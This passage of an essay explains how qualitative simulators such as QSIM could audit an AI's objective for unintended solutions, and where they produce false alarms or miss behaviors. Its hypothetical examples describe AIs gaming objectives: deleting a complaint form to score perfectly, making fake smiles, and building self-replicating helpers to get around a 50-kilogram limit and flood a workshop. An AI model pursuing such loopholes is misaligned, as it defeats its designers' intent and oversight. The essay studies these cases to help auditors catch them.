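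Their main example is a satellite whose solar panels charge a battery. Too much charging damages the battery, so a controller opens a relay and cuts off the current when the voltage rises above 33.8 volts. Suppose a simulator lists three behaviors after the voltage passes that limit, two of them with a broken wire between the controller and the relay:

| What happens next | Does the voltage fall? | Did the controller cause it? |
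|---|---|---|
| The controller opens the relay | yes | yes |
| The wire is broken, but the satellite enters Earth's shadow | yes | no |
| The wire is broken, and the sun keeps shining | no | no |

A check for falling voltage accepts the first two rows. A CFRL description that requires the voltage to fall by function of the controller accepts only the first, so it flags the second, where the shadow happened to save the battery.

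The same idea would apply to the AI that produces smiles. The designers could require that its actions make people happier and that the happiness cause the smiles. An entry with molecular faces would fail because happiness plays no part in producing them. But heroin might pass if its effects count as happiness in the model. The designers would then have to define happiness more carefully, and they might overlook something in that definition, as they did in the objective.

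Requiring a particular route can also flag good solutions that the designers did not expect, since an AI may find a better method than theirs. CFRL reduces this problem by letting a designer name a component without specifying how it contributes. In the smile example, the designers could require that the smiles come from happiness without specifying how the AI makes people happy.

Such descriptions take a lot of work to write. An early version of the Aberystwyth software described a function as a set of states and the transitions between them. According to Price and colleagues, engineers found these descriptions hard to construct and hard to link to the circuit, so the group replaced them with labels. CFRL descriptions also contain causal links. Vescovi and colleagues reported only initial tests, including the satellite, and warned that a poorly designed checking program could require an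 exponential search. In *How Things Are Intended to Work*, Iwasaki, Fikes and colleagues (1993) proposed using CFRL descriptions to give designers feedback during design, when flaws are easier to correct.

CFRL compares a description with one sequence of states at a time. In *Qualitative Reasoning about Function*, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (1993) consider this enough to explain a simulation's result but not to reason about function in general, so they propose using total envisionments instead. An auditor would need total envisionments to check the route on every path the AI could take.

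### Comparing lists with and without a part

David Franke, a doctoral student of Kuipers, defined purpose without tracing causes at all. In *A Theory of Teleology* (Franke, 1992), the purpose of a design change depends on the difference it makes to the list of behaviors. A change guarantees a requirement if both of these are true:

- At least one behavior of the old design violates the requirement.
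- Every behavior of the new design satisfies it.

Franke demonstrates this with a steam boiler that sits between a flame and the cooler surrounding air. QSIM lists three behaviors, in which the pressure settles below a safe maximum, exactly at it, or above it. Franke then adds a pressure sensor that controls the flame. QSIM again lists three behaviors, but the pressure never exceeds the maximum in any of them. A program can therefore record that the sensor's purpose is to keep the pressure within the safe limit.

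Designers could use this comparison to test whether a safeguard in an objective has any effect. They could list and rank the behaviors with and without a new penalty. If a flood outranks the intended behavior in some cauldrons without the penalty but in none with it, the penalty works. If the flood's ranking stays the same, the penalty has no effect on the problem.

Franke's method assigns credit based on the whole list of behaviors, so it cannot replace a causal check. Suppose a satellite's battery can overcharge without the controller but not with it. The method then credits the controller with protecting the battery, even in a behavior where Earth's shadow cut off the current before the controller had to act.

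The coverage guarantee also supports only the second of Franke's conditions. If the old design's violation is spurious, the new part gets credit for preventing something that could never have happened.

### Passing for a trivial reason

A related problem arises in model checking, the automatic testing of a system model against a formal requirement. For example, a system that never generates a request satisfies the requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call such a result vacuous and say that it misleads users into thinking a system is correct, which is a serious problem in practice. The mistake is easy to overlook because, as *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* explains, most model checkers produce a counterexample when a requirement fails but usually give no further information when it holds.

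The original test for vacuity changes part of the requirement and checks whether the answer changes too. In the example, we can replace "eventually receives an acknowledgment" with a condition that is always false. The new statement can be true only if there are no requests. If the system still passes, its success did not depend on acknowledgments. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* describes another aid, the "interesting witness," a behavior that satisfies the requirement nontrivially. In the example, this would be a behavior in which an acknowledgment follows a request.

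For an AI, a trivial way to satisfy a requirement can be an unintended solution. If a company tells an AI to make sure every customer complaint gets a reply within a day, the AI could get a perfect score by removing the complaint form from the company's website. An auditor could apply the vacuity test to each high-ranking behavior separately and flag this one, because it leaves no complaints to answer.

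A person would still have to judge the flagged entry, since a company with excellent products might also receive no complaints. The test also misses solutions that are bad but not vacuous. An AI that answers every complaint with an empty form letter would pass, because complaints occur and each one gets a reply on time.

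## Listed behaviors that cannot happen

In 1986 Kuipers proved the coverage guarantee, which says that a simulator's list contains every possible behavior. He and other researchers had also hoped to prove that the list contains nothing else, but he refuted this with the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. QSIM's list for the spring includes the real behavior, a swing that repeats forever, but also oscillations that grow in some periods and shrink in others, which no frictionless spring can produce.

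### The weight on a spring

The model has three variables: the weight's position x, measured from the spring's resting point, its velocity v and its acceleration a. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. The remaining constraint is that a falls as x rises and is zero when x is zero, so the spring always pulls the weight back toward the resting point. The weight starts at the resting point with velocity V*.

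QSIM simulates nearly all of the first cycle without branching. The weight moves out, turns, passes back through the center, turns on the other side and returns. As it approaches the center again, x and a are heading for zero and v is rising toward V*. The constraint between x and a forces them to reach zero together. Nothing in the model determines when v reaches V*, so there are three possibilities:

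- v reaches V* just as the weight reaches the center. This repeats the starting state, so the behavior is a cycle.
- The weight reaches the center while v is still below V*. The swing has shrunk.
- v passes V* before the weight reaches the center. The swing has grown.

QSIM lists all three. If the swing has grown or shrunk, a similar choice comes up in the next period, and the program has no rule that makes the later choices agree with the first.

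Exact numbers show why the local checks cannot decide. Suppose a = −x and V* = 1, so that the real weight swings between −1 and 1. Just before the branch, QSIM's description is that x is between −1 and 0 and rising, and v is between 0 and 1 and rising. All three of these points fit that description:

| Position | Velocity | Speed on reaching the center |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.51 |
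| −0.9 | 0.9 | about 1.27 |

Each row belongs to a real motion of this spring, but only the first belongs to a weight that started at V* = 1. A numerical simulation stays on the right motion because it keeps the exact position and velocity, which together determine the energy. The qualitative description loses that information. *Reasons and Filters for Spurious Behaviors* (Struss, 1988) describes the result as a merger of different solutions, in which the simulator follows one motion for a while and then continues along another. The simulator can even merge the motions of two different springs that fit the same model.

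Conservation of energy settles the question. Write h(x) for the strength of the pull, so that a = −h(x), and H(x) for the energy stored in the spring, which is zero at the center and changes with x at the rate h(x). For a weight of mass 1, the total energy is

E = ½v² + H(x).

The rate of change of E over time is v·a + h(x)·v = −h(x)·v + h(x)·v = 0, so E is constant. At the center all the energy is in the motion, so the weight must pass through at speed V* every time. This holds for any spring that fits the model, so every growing or shrinking swing on the list is spurious.

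When Kuipers added conservation of energy to the model as a constraint, QSIM listed only the repeating swing. But he had recognized the physics himself, and he saw no clear way for a program to derive such a law for an arbitrary mechanism. *Spurious Behaviors in Qualitative Prediction* (Hall, 1988) likewise called the energy constraint special-case knowledge. Researchers soon automated part of this step. QSIM included reasoning about energy by 1990, according to *An Assessment of Current Qualitative Simulation Techniques* (Fouche and Kuipers, 1990).

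Struss found another way to remove the impossible swings. He plotted velocity against position, so that each motion traces a curve. Two curves of the same system cannot cross, because each point on the plot determines all the motion that follows. For the frictionless spring, reversing time and velocity together leaves the equations unchanged. The lower half of the plot is therefore a mirror image of the upper half, and every curve must close on itself.

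The ban on crossing also helps when there is friction. If one swing is smaller than the one before, later swings must keep shrinking, since a larger one would have to cross the earlier path. Kuipers (1993) notes that he and Lee independently developed a similar test. Struss expected strong results only for systems that two quantities describe completely, such as position and velocity. With three quantities, curves can pass around each other without crossing.

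### An objective that rewards larger swings

Suppose an AI sets the weight moving at V*, and its objective is the greatest distance the weight reaches over many periods. The real weight swings equally far in every period, so the AI's score is the distance the weight reaches in the first period.

Without the energy constraint, ten branches would produce 1,024 histories even if the swing could only grow or shrink at each one, and all of them would be spurious. Half would score higher than the real behavior because the swing grows at the first branch. In the highest-scoring history, the swing grows at every branch. An auditor would report that the best way to meet the objective is to let the weight swing farther and farther until it hits something.

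Ranking behaviors by score may make this problem worse. Laws such as the conservation of energy limit what a system can achieve, so a behavior that breaks one can easily score higher than any possible behavior. Spurious behaviors could therefore be rare in the full list but common among the entries an auditor reads first.

The growing swing would be a real unintended solution if the AI could keep pushing the weight in time with its motion. Each push would add energy, so the energy constraint would no longer hold. An auditor who kept that constraint in the model would wrongly rule the solution out.

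### Other causes

The spring's spurious behaviors come from checking one step at a time. Over the next two decades, researchers traced other spurious behaviors to more specific gaps in the simulator's mathematics. Yılmaz and Say survey these gaps.

Some impossible behaviors appear when the same variable occurs twice in one constraint, as Struss found. In A + Z = A, where A is positive, Z must be zero, but a program that checks only signs also accepts a positive Z, because a positive number plus a positive number is positive. In effect, it lets the two copies of A be different numbers, as in 3 + 2 = 5. The same fault made one of the score ranges for the flooded cauldron too wide. The fix is to simplify the equation before checking it. Struss (1987) showed in *Mathematical Aspects of Qualitative Reasoning* that even changing the order of the terms in an expression can change QSIM's results.

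Simplifying is harder when the repeated variable does not cancel. Hall's example is y′ = y − y², where y′ is the rate of change of y. In qualitative form, this is one unknown rising function of y minus another, which leaves y′ almost unconstrained. Hall split the range at y = ½. Below that point y′ rises with y, and above it y′ falls as y rises, so a single relation is enough in each region. When he simulated this version by hand, he got no behaviors impossible under the new constraints. But the split requires the exact equation, which the user of a qualitative simulator may not have.

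Another cause is dividing zero by zero. For example, a model of a car starting from rest might include the constraint average speed × time = distance. At the start, time and distance are both zero, so any average speed satisfies the constraint, even 50 miles an hour. By L'Hôpital's rule, when two quantities approach zero together, their ratio approaches the ratio of their rates of change, if that ratio has a limit. The average speed at the start must therefore equal the car's actual speed, which is zero. In 1998, Say showed that QSIM listed some spurious behaviors because it did not enforce this rule.

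A simulator can also list an event as happening in finite time when the system only approaches it. Hall describes a falling rock whose air resistance is proportional to its speed. The rock gets ever closer to a final speed but never reaches it. In suitable units, it has about 63% of that speed after one unit of time and more than 99% after five. QSIM also listed a fall in which the rock reaches its final speed in finite time and then stays there. If an objective paid a bonus for reaching exactly that speed, this entry would be a false alarm.

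Ignoring durations can make a simulator list impossible behaviors even when all the times are finite. Struss imagines two equal weights on equal springs, side by side, with a thin hair between them. Someone pulls both weights the same distance from the center and releases them together. The hair breaks if it stretches to one and a half times that distance. In reality, the weights stay side by side and the hair does not break. Most qualitative simulators do not record how long a weight stays in each state, so they list a behavior in which one weight reaches the far side while the other has barely moved. The weights are then almost twice as far apart as the distance they were pulled, and the hair breaks. Könik and Say later showed that a model can contain enough information about durations for a program to rule out some listed behaviors by checking whether the durations are consistent.

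The last cause is numerical information hidden in a model that seems to have no numbers. If a model contains a positive constant ONE and the constraint ONE × ONE = ONE, the constant must be exactly 1. Taşdemir and Say build TWO as ONE + ONE, THREE as TWO + ONE, and so on up to FIVE in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*. A modeler could also define SIX as TWO × THREE. If FIVE and SIX are landmarks for a rising water level, a program that doesn't work out their values may list a behavior in which the water reaches SIX before FIVE. In 2003, Say showed that avoiding all such errors would require a program that can compare any two members of a very large class of real numbers.

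### Why each discovery came with a cure

Yılmaz and Say consider these discoveries good news for people who use simulators. To call a listed behavior spurious, a researcher must prove that it contradicts the model. The proof relies on a general fact, such as the conservation of energy or l'Hôpital's rule, and a program can check other behaviors against the same fact. Researchers can therefore turn each proof into a filter that removes spurious behaviors and preserves the coverage guarantee.

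A filter that rests on an assumption instead of a proof can delete real behaviors. To reduce chatter, Kuipers and Chiu had QSIM work out which way a quantity would move after a turning point from the way its graph curves there. Their method assumes that the rising and falling functions in the model are nearly straight lines. Hall constructed a case where this assumption fails. In it, a quantity B follows the formula

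B = t⁴ − 18t² + 100.

After t = 1, B falls to 19 at t = 3 and then rises. The method wrongly computes a downward curvature at t = 3, so it deletes the real behavior, in which B rises, and keeps a spurious one. An auditor who wants the coverage guarantee must therefore know what justifies each filter.

For years it seemed possible that researchers would find every cause of these impossible behaviors and write a filter for each. The simulator would then list all the real behaviors and no others.

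### Why no set of filters is enough

Say and Akın proved in 2003 that any program using QSIM's language for its input and output and having the coverage guarantee will list spurious behaviors for some models. This includes programs that work nothing like QSIM.

Say and Akın's proof uses Hilbert's Tenth Problem, which is to find a procedure that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4, while x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no procedure can give the right answer for every such equation. Say and Akın showed that a perfect simulator would provide such a procedure.

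Yılmaz (2005) describes the construction in detail in *Computability-Theoretic Limitations of Qualitative Simulation*. Let the equation be P = 0, with unknowns x₁ to xₙ.

1. **Build the whole numbers.** If A is not zero, the constraint A × B = A forces B to be 1. Addition then gives 2, 3 and any other whole number that the equation needs.
2. **Build the polynomial.** Represent each unknown by a constant whose value the model leaves open. Combine these constants through addition and multiplication constraints until one variable equals P.
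3. **Build π.** The arctangent of a number approaches π/2 as the number grows without limit. QSIM has a landmark for infinity, so a model can define another landmark that must equal π/2.
4. **Build the sine function.** Define it through its inverse. The inverse covers only part of a wave, so the model switches between operating regions to assemble the whole curve.
5. **Require whole numbers.** The sine of πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number. The model can therefore include the condition

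   sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ) + P² = 0.

No square is negative, so every term must be zero, which happens only if the unknowns are all whole numbers that solve the equation. The simulator then runs once for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of initial operating regions. The equation has a solution exactly when the simulator accepts the starting state in at least one run.

A perfect simulator would have to reject every contradictory starting state in finite time. It would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich showed to be impossible. A simulator with the coverage guarantee must keep any behavior it cannot disprove, so for some equations without a solution, it will keep behaviors that cannot happen.

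Unlike the earlier discoveries, this proof doesn't identify a particular spurious behavior, so it doesn't provide a filter. The theorem rules out a single program that settles every case, but it doesn't show that any particular false alarm is impossible to expose. An auditor may still be able to settle a given case by finding the right argument, as Kuipers did for the spring.

### Simpler languages have the same problem

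Say and Akın's construction needs infinity, operating regions and several types of constraint, so researchers might avoid the theorem by giving the simulator a simpler language. In 2006, Yılmaz and Say ruled out many such languages, mostly by showing that a qualitative model written in them can still imitate a computer.

The computer they chose is a register machine. It has a fixed set of registers, each holding a whole number of any size. It needs only three instructions, which set a register to zero, add one to a register, or compare two registers and jump to another instruction if they are equal. With these, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

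Yılmaz and Say translate its programs into QSIM models as follows:

- Each instruction becomes an operating region. A clock variable rises from 0 to 1, and a transition rule then moves the simulation to the region for the next instruction.
- In a region that adds one, the register's variable rises together with the clock, so it gains exactly 1.
- In a region that compares two registers, another variable equals the difference between them. The next region depends on whether that difference is zero.
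- The region for the end of the program requires a certain constant to be 0, although the model has fixed it at 1 from the start.

If the program ever stops, the model becomes inconsistent, so the model's starting state is possible only if the program runs forever. A perfect simulator could therefore determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, another task that no procedure can perform in every case.

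One of their sample programs adds two numbers with five instructions, so its model has seven operating regions, one for each instruction and two for the beginning and end. To add 2 and 3, the program carries out 14 instructions and stops, so a simulator that follows the model step by step will reach the contradiction and can then reject the starting state. Adding 2 and a billion takes more than four billion instructions. If a program never stops, a simulator that follows it step by step will never determine whether to reject the starting state.

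With variations on this method, and a new version of the argument from Hilbert's problem for the last row, Yılmaz and Say proved that no perfect simulator exists for any of these languages:

| Constraints in the language | Other restrictions |
|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication, constants | Every variable starts at an exactly known value, and none is ever negative |
| Addition, constants | None |
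| Addition, constants, rates of change | Variables cannot jump when the operating region changes |
| Addition, multiplication, constants, rates of change | Only one operating region |

None of these languages includes M+ or M−, the constraints for unknown rising and falling functions, so the vagueness of those functions does not cause the problem. The first row shows that exact starting values don't prevent it. Yılmaz and Say write that a still weaker language might avoid it, for instance one that cannot distinguish negative numbers from others. But the user would learn from its output only that everything is possible.

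Languages in the table can describe ordinary systems. The U-tube model uses addition and constants, and it changes region when tank B bursts, so the theorem applies to its language. But all three behaviors listed for the model are real. The theorem proves that some models in the language produce spurious behaviors, not how common those behaviors are.

### Every simulator has a blind spot

A more modest goal would be a simulator that removes every behavior that can be proved spurious. Taşdemir and Say showed in 2007 that this is also impossible for any simulator that has the coverage guarantee, begins to give an answer within a finite time, and never takes back what it has printed. QSIM does not always meet the last condition, since it can delete a long branch when every continuation turns out to lead to a contradiction.

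Call the simulator Q. Taşdemir and Say construct a model M that contains a register-machine program. The program runs Q on M itself and waits for the result. There are two possibilities:

- If Q rejects M, the program ends normally. M then has a real behavior that Q has left out, so Q does not have the coverage guarantee.
- If Q accepts M, the program moves to a region that contains a contradiction. M then has no real behavior, and everything Q lists for it is spurious.

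Since Q has the coverage guarantee, it must accept M and list an impossible behavior. Programming Q to recognize M and reject it would not avoid this, because the rejection would make M consistent. A different simulator can run the same model, find that Q accepts it, reach the contradiction and correctly reject M. Taşdemir (2007), in *Blind Spots of Qualitative Simulators*, calls M the blind spot of Q. The argument resembles that of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

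An auditor could run several simulators and delete any behavior that one of them disproves. If each simulator has the coverage guarantee, the shorter list has it too. This would remove some false alarms, but the combination is itself a simulator, so if it has the same properties, it will still list behaviors that cannot happen in some cases.

Taşdemir and Say also found that, for infinitely many models, the time needed to detect a contradiction grows exponentially with the size of the model. A program could detect the contradiction with enough time, but under any practical time limit it will have to start listing spurious behaviors first.

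### What false alarms cost

None of these results weakens the coverage guarantee, but they leave the auditor to find out which of the bad entries can happen.

The first problem is that the histories take a long time to review. At one minute each, the spring's 1,024 histories would take about 17 hours to read, and investigating them would take longer.

Designers may also respond to a false alarm by forbidding something harmless, which makes the real system worse. To prevent a growing swing that could never happen, they might add a damper to the spring or penalize the AI for large movements. The damper would stop the steady swing they wanted, and the penalty could lead the AI to start the weight more gently than they intended.

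False alarms may lead to a more serious mistake if auditors learn to ignore warnings. The engineer who saw eight headlamps light up first suspected the model, even though the tool had a good record. An auditor who had just dismissed hundreds of impossible swings would have much more reason to dismiss the next strange entry without examining it closely.

An auditor can show that an entry is real by finding exact numbers and functions that fit the model and produce it, or show that it is spurious by proving that it contradicts the model. Programs can help with both, and many entries will be easy to settle. The limit on simulators applies here too. For any pair of programs that do these two jobs without error, there are models for which neither program ever finishes.

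An auditor could simulate thousands of frictionless springs numerically, and apart from rounding errors, none would show a growing swing. That would be a good reason to suspect that the entry is spurious, but it would not rule out a growing swing in a spring the auditor hadn't simulated. The energy argument rules it out for every frictionless spring in a few lines, provided that somebody thinks of it.

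Some entries will still be unresolved when time for the audit runs out. Deleting them because they look implausible would give up the coverage guarantee, and unintended solutions often look implausible. Keeping them, labeled as unresolved, is safer and lets the designers weigh the harm each behavior would do against the drawbacks of preventing it. A simple safeguard may be worth adding even against a behavior that might be impossible, but abandoning a useful design usually requires stronger evidence that the behavior can occur.

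Kuipers noted that if the model is consistent and QSIM lists only one behavior, that behavior must be real, because the list has to contain at least one real behavior. The modeler can show that a handwritten model is consistent by giving an ordinary differential equation that fits it.

### Whether the hard cases matter in practice

Taşdemir and Say concede that a sensible user would not normally submit models like their undecidable ones. Checking a water tank, for example, does not require encoding a polynomial or making a simulator examine itself. Some evidence also suggests that filters can handle practical cases. Price reported that AutoSteve found the classic sneak circuits without raising any false alarms, and each known class of spurious behavior in the survey by Yılmaz and Say has a cure.

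This answer is right about what the theorems prove, but it is too optimistic about filters. Researchers were still discovering new classes of spurious behavior in 2003, seventeen years after Kuipers published the spring example, so nobody could be confident that the list of causes was complete. The filters also work best on a narrow range of systems. Energy arguments need a suitable conservation law, and Struss expected little from his geometric tests when more than two quantities matter. De Jong's review, written after most of these fixes were available, still listed spurious behaviors among the method's main problems. AutoSteve avoided much of the difficulty because its circuits have no branching histories.

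The undecidable cases also look less contrived when the audited system is an AI that uses computers. Counters, comparisons and jumps are unusual in a model of a water tank but basic to software. Suppose an AI gets a point if a program it writes eventually stops. To rank the AI's options, the auditor has to know which programs stop, which is the halting problem.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle settle each case by examining every state the machine can be in. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to examine. The practical obstacle for real software is therefore time, as in Taşdemir and Say's exponential cases.

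An auditor can avoid most of this work by leaving out the details of the software. The model might include only the fact that a program either stops or keeps running, and the simulator would then list both outcomes for every program the AI could write. The list would still include what the real program does, but one of the two outcomes is impossible for any given program, so the simpler model produces more false alarms.

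## Possible behaviors that the list leaves out

A false alarm takes up an auditor's time, but a missing behavior can make a dangerous objective look safe, and the auditor can't tell from the list that anything is missing. The list is guaranteed to include every possible behavior only if the system fits the model, and the AI's real surroundings may not.

### The condition an audit needs

The coverage guarantee is R ⊆ L, where L is the list and R the set of behaviors of all systems that fit the model. An audit needs a similar statement about the real world. In Arbital's scheme, the AI searches the policy set Π_M. Let W be the set of everything those policies could bring about, described in the model's variables and landmarks. The audit needs

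W ⊆ L.

The inclusion condition requires that, whatever policy the AI chooses, the result matches an entry on the list L. If the high-scoring policy π₀ leads to something outside L, ranking the entries in L won't reveal it.

The natural way to establish the condition is to show that the real system fits the model, so that W ⊆ R, and then apply the coverage guarantee. This argument fails if the model omits something the AI can use, or if the simulator wrongly deletes a behavior.

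Entries can satisfy the condition and still be too coarse to help anyone. In a cauldron model with no variable for water on the floor, a flood would match the entry "full to the rim, tap open," and a reader would see nothing wrong.

### Real behaviors that a simulator deleted

The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that every filter deletes only contradictions. *Improved Infinity Filtering in Qualitative Simulation* (Say, 1998) shows that one filter in standard QSIM also deleted possibilities that were not contradictory.

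In Say's example, someone pulls a small rock straight up at a constant speed. A lamp on a post to the left casts the rock's shadow on the ground to the right. Let h be the height of the lamp, d the distance from the post to the rock's path, Y the height of the rock, and X the distance from the rock's starting point to the shadow. Then

X · (h − Y) = d · Y.

If the lamp is 4 meters high and 3 meters from the rock's path, the shadow is 3 meters from the path when the rock is 2 meters up, 9 meters when the rock is at 3 meters, and 117 meters when it is at 3.9 meters. As the rock approaches the lamp's height, the shadow's distance goes to infinity within a few seconds. This is the only behavior possible in this system, yet QSIM returned an empty list, the result it gives for a model that contradicts itself.

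The error was in QSIM's check on multiplication. The rate of change of a product is the sum of two terms, each one factor times the other's rate of change. At the last moment, the first term is the infinite distance X times the negative rate of change of h − Y. The second is h − Y, which is now zero, times the speed of the shadow. QSIM treated zero times anything as zero, so it got a negative total. But d · Y is rising, so QSIM found a contradiction and deleted the state.

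But the shadow's speed is infinite at that moment, and zero times infinity need not be zero. If the rock rises at 1 meter per second, the two terms at a height of 3.9 meters are −117 and 120. They add up to 3, which is positive, as it should be. Say's corrected program skips the check when it cannot determine the sign of a term.

The theorem dates from 1986, and Say corrected the algorithm as Kuipers described it in 1994. An empty list is at least easy to notice, because a consistent model must have some behavior. In a model with several branches, the same error could delete only the branch in which a quantity runs to infinity, and nobody would have a reason to look for the missing branch.

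A more serious loss comes from an optional filter that Kuipers and Chiu designed to reduce chatter. Hall showed that it could delete a real behavior, and *Limitations Imposed by the Sign-Equality Assumption in Qualitative Simulation* (Say, 1997) later identified which systems the filtered list still covers.

One of the systems is a pair of tanks, both empty at the start. Water runs into tank A at a constant rate, A drains into tank B below it, and B drains away. Each tank's outflow is an unknown rising function of the amount of water in it. The net flow into B, which is A's outflow minus B's, starts at zero and rises. After that, the basic model allows it to go up and down any number of times.

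The filter resolves this by finding which way the graph of the net flow bends at each turning point. The bend depends on how the two outflows bend, which the program cannot work out because the outflow functions are unknown. It therefore makes the sign-equality assumption, which is that each outflow bends the same way as the amount of water in its tank.

The amount in A is rising more and more slowly, so its graph bends downward. When the net flow into B reaches a turning point, the amount in B is rising at a momentarily constant rate, so its graph doesn't bend. QSIM derives from this that the net flow bends downward at every turning point. Every turning point is then a peak, and since two peaks would need a low point between them, there can be only one. QSIM therefore lists a single behavior, in which the net flow into B rises to one peak and then falls to zero.

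Say's contribution was to ask what this requires of tank B. Write b for the amount of water in B and g(b) for its outflow. The second derivative of the outflow, which measures its bend, is

g′(b) · b″ + g″(b) · (b′)².

At the turning point b″ is zero, so the first term disappears. The assumption requires the whole expression to be zero, and b′ is positive, so g″(b) must be zero. But water leaves a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of its depth, which makes g(b) a multiple of √b in an upright cylinder. The graph of √b bends downward everywhere, so g″(b) is never zero and tank B cannot be an upright cylinder.

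The filter also uses the assumption to delete a later state, so g″ must be zero at two different water levels. The simplest tank that meets this condition narrows toward the top, with its cross-section halving whenever the height quadruples. An upright cylinder may still behave as the list predicts, but the list doesn't prove that it will.

Some tanks certainly behave in ways that the filtered list leaves out. Suppose tank A is wide at the bottom and has a tall, thin stack on top, a shape Kuipers used to show that the filter can fail. While the wide part fills slowly, the net flow into B peaks and then falls as B's outflow catches up. When the water reaches the stack, its depth and A's outflow rise quickly, and the net flow into B climbs to a second peak that can be much higher than the first. If an objective rewarded the highest net flow into B, the list would then be missing the best-scoring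 moment.

Say also examined a U-tube with water running into the first tank and a hole in the bottom of the second. There the filter requires the second tank's pressure and outflow curves to both be straight at the same water level. Pressure is proportional to depth and outflow to the square root of depth, so this is impossible if the tank has a smooth shape. The filtered list therefore does not cover any such tank.

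An auditor can avoid the problem by leaving this filter off and merging the chatter into one abstract state, which preserves the coverage guarantee. Another remedy, which Say suggested, is to keep the useful parts of the method and have the user supply the information about bending. Both remedies depend on knowing that the filter makes an assumption, and a reader who sees only a short, tidy list can't tell that it does.

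### What the model leaves out

Even a perfect simulator can miss real behaviors if a single constraint in its model is wrong. The cauldron model assumes that the leak gets stronger with every added drop of water, as M+ requires. If the real leak is a hole in the side, above MARK, water below the hole never leaks. The AI could then fill the cauldron to a level between MARK and the hole, close the tap, and keep the water there indefinitely. The list leaves this behavior out because the water always drains in the model after the tap closes. The omission is harmless in this case, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that an AI rewarded for keeping the water above MARK has to keep adding more.

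A modeler can also leave out the point at which a system starts to work differently. In one test case, Say modeled a bathtub with a constant inflow and "deliberately overlooked" the possibility of overflow. QSIM lists one behavior, in which the water rises to an equilibrium. Say's improved program adds that the water takes infinitely long to get there. The second result is more precise, but both are wrong for a tub with a strong tap and a low rim, which can overflow before the water reaches equilibrium.

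QSIM does not check for such omissions. Kuipers describes transition conditions as optional in a model. In his U-tube model, the amounts of water have capacities as landmarks, but the pressures have no landmark between zero and infinity, so the model contains no pressure at which the channel between the tanks would split. An auditor could look for similar gaps by taking each quantity that can rise without limit and asking what would break first in the real system.

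Programs that build models from a library rely on the closed-world assumption that nothing influences a quantity except the influences the program has found. They can hardly do without it. For example, heat flowing out of a pot cools the water only if no other flow brings in as much heat, so a program that always allowed for an unknown second flow could never conclude that the water cools.

The assumption can fail because the library lacks a process, or because the scenario leaves out the objects that would trigger it. Even if the library includes boiling, the simulation will not include steam if the user left out the stove. An engineer can inspect a sealed device on a bench and be fairly confident that nothing is missing from the scenario. The assumption is much less safe when something in the scenario can bring in new objects, as an AI might.

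A boiler gives a simple case of an omission that nobody made by mistake. Bredeweg (1992), in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour*, describes a closed container of water on a heater and an answer that a qualitative reasoner might give about it:

| State | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure rise | explosion, boiling, or equal temperatures |
| The water boils | explosion, equal temperatures, or all steam |
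| All the water has turned to steam | explosion or equal temperatures |
| Water or steam reaches the heater's temperature | nothing further |
| The container explodes | nothing further |

There are six paths through these states, and three end in an explosion. Bredeweg points out that the description has no state in which the water starts boiling at the moment the container explodes, although this is possible in principle. He left it out to keep the answer understandable.

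The omission wouldn't matter to an auditor who wanted to know whether the boiler can explode. QSIM would also normally restore the missing state, because it considers ties automatically if the model has landmarks for the boiling point and the bursting pressure. Leaving out exact coincidences is reasonable when they could happen only by chance, but it is riskier when an AI is involved, because the AI could arrange a coincidence that benefits it.

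### Options that the AI creates

In Yudkowsky's extension of the cauldron story, the designers try to prevent a flood by forbidding the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The AI uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, the helpers build more helpers, and together they flood the workshop.

Suppose the AI carries buckets instead of opening a tap, a full bucket weighs 10 kilograms, and the cauldron holds 6 buckets. The intended 4 buckets weigh 40 kilograms, which is within the limit. In a model with this limit, the AI can add at most 5 buckets, so the floor stays dry in every listed behavior. The coverage guarantee then proves that no flood is possible in any system that fits the model.

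Suppose a helper also weighs 10 kilograms and has the same limit as the AI. The AI builds 5 helpers, they build 25, and those build 125. If each of the last 125 carries 5 buckets, 625 buckets reach the cauldron, and no machine has moved more than 50 kilograms. The proof was correct only under the assumption that the AI alone carries water.

A graph like Forbus's represents every plan that combines a fixed set of actions. Building a helper adds an agent with its own actions, so the modeler has to provide for it in advance. A variable for the number of helpers would add this flood to the list, but the list would still leave out an AI that persuades a person to carry the water or diverts a pipe.

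A more general remedy is to add an inflow of unknown size and source. The inclusion condition then holds for water in the cauldron no matter who or what brings it. But the unknown inflow might begin at any time, so the flood now appears after every plan, including the intended one, and the list no longer distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

Repairing the objective after each audit makes omissions from the list more important. Suppose designers list the behaviors, find a bad entry with a high score, add a rule against it, and repeat until no bad entry outranks the intended one. Any bad option that still scores higher is then missing from the list, and a capable AI that maximizes its score will look for such an option. The designers may have chosen the 50-kilogram limit because they found the first flood on a list, and the limit then gave the AI a reason to build helpers.

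### Yudkowsky's criticism of qualitative reasoning about AI

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticizes the reasoning behind plans such as rewarding an AI for smiles. It compares this reasoning to qualitative physics and lists seven problems with it. Yudkowsky was criticizing people who reason this way in their heads, not programs like QSIM, so some of the problems may not apply to an audit.

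Yudkowsky says that people picture a single, normal course of events, and this is the mistake a program avoids best. QSIM lists the bursting tank next to the two uneventful outcomes and does not mark any of them as normal. But Yudkowsky adds that people also assume "no interactions not specified in the graph." A simulator has the same limitation, because it generates every course of events that its model allows but leaves out any interaction missing from the model.

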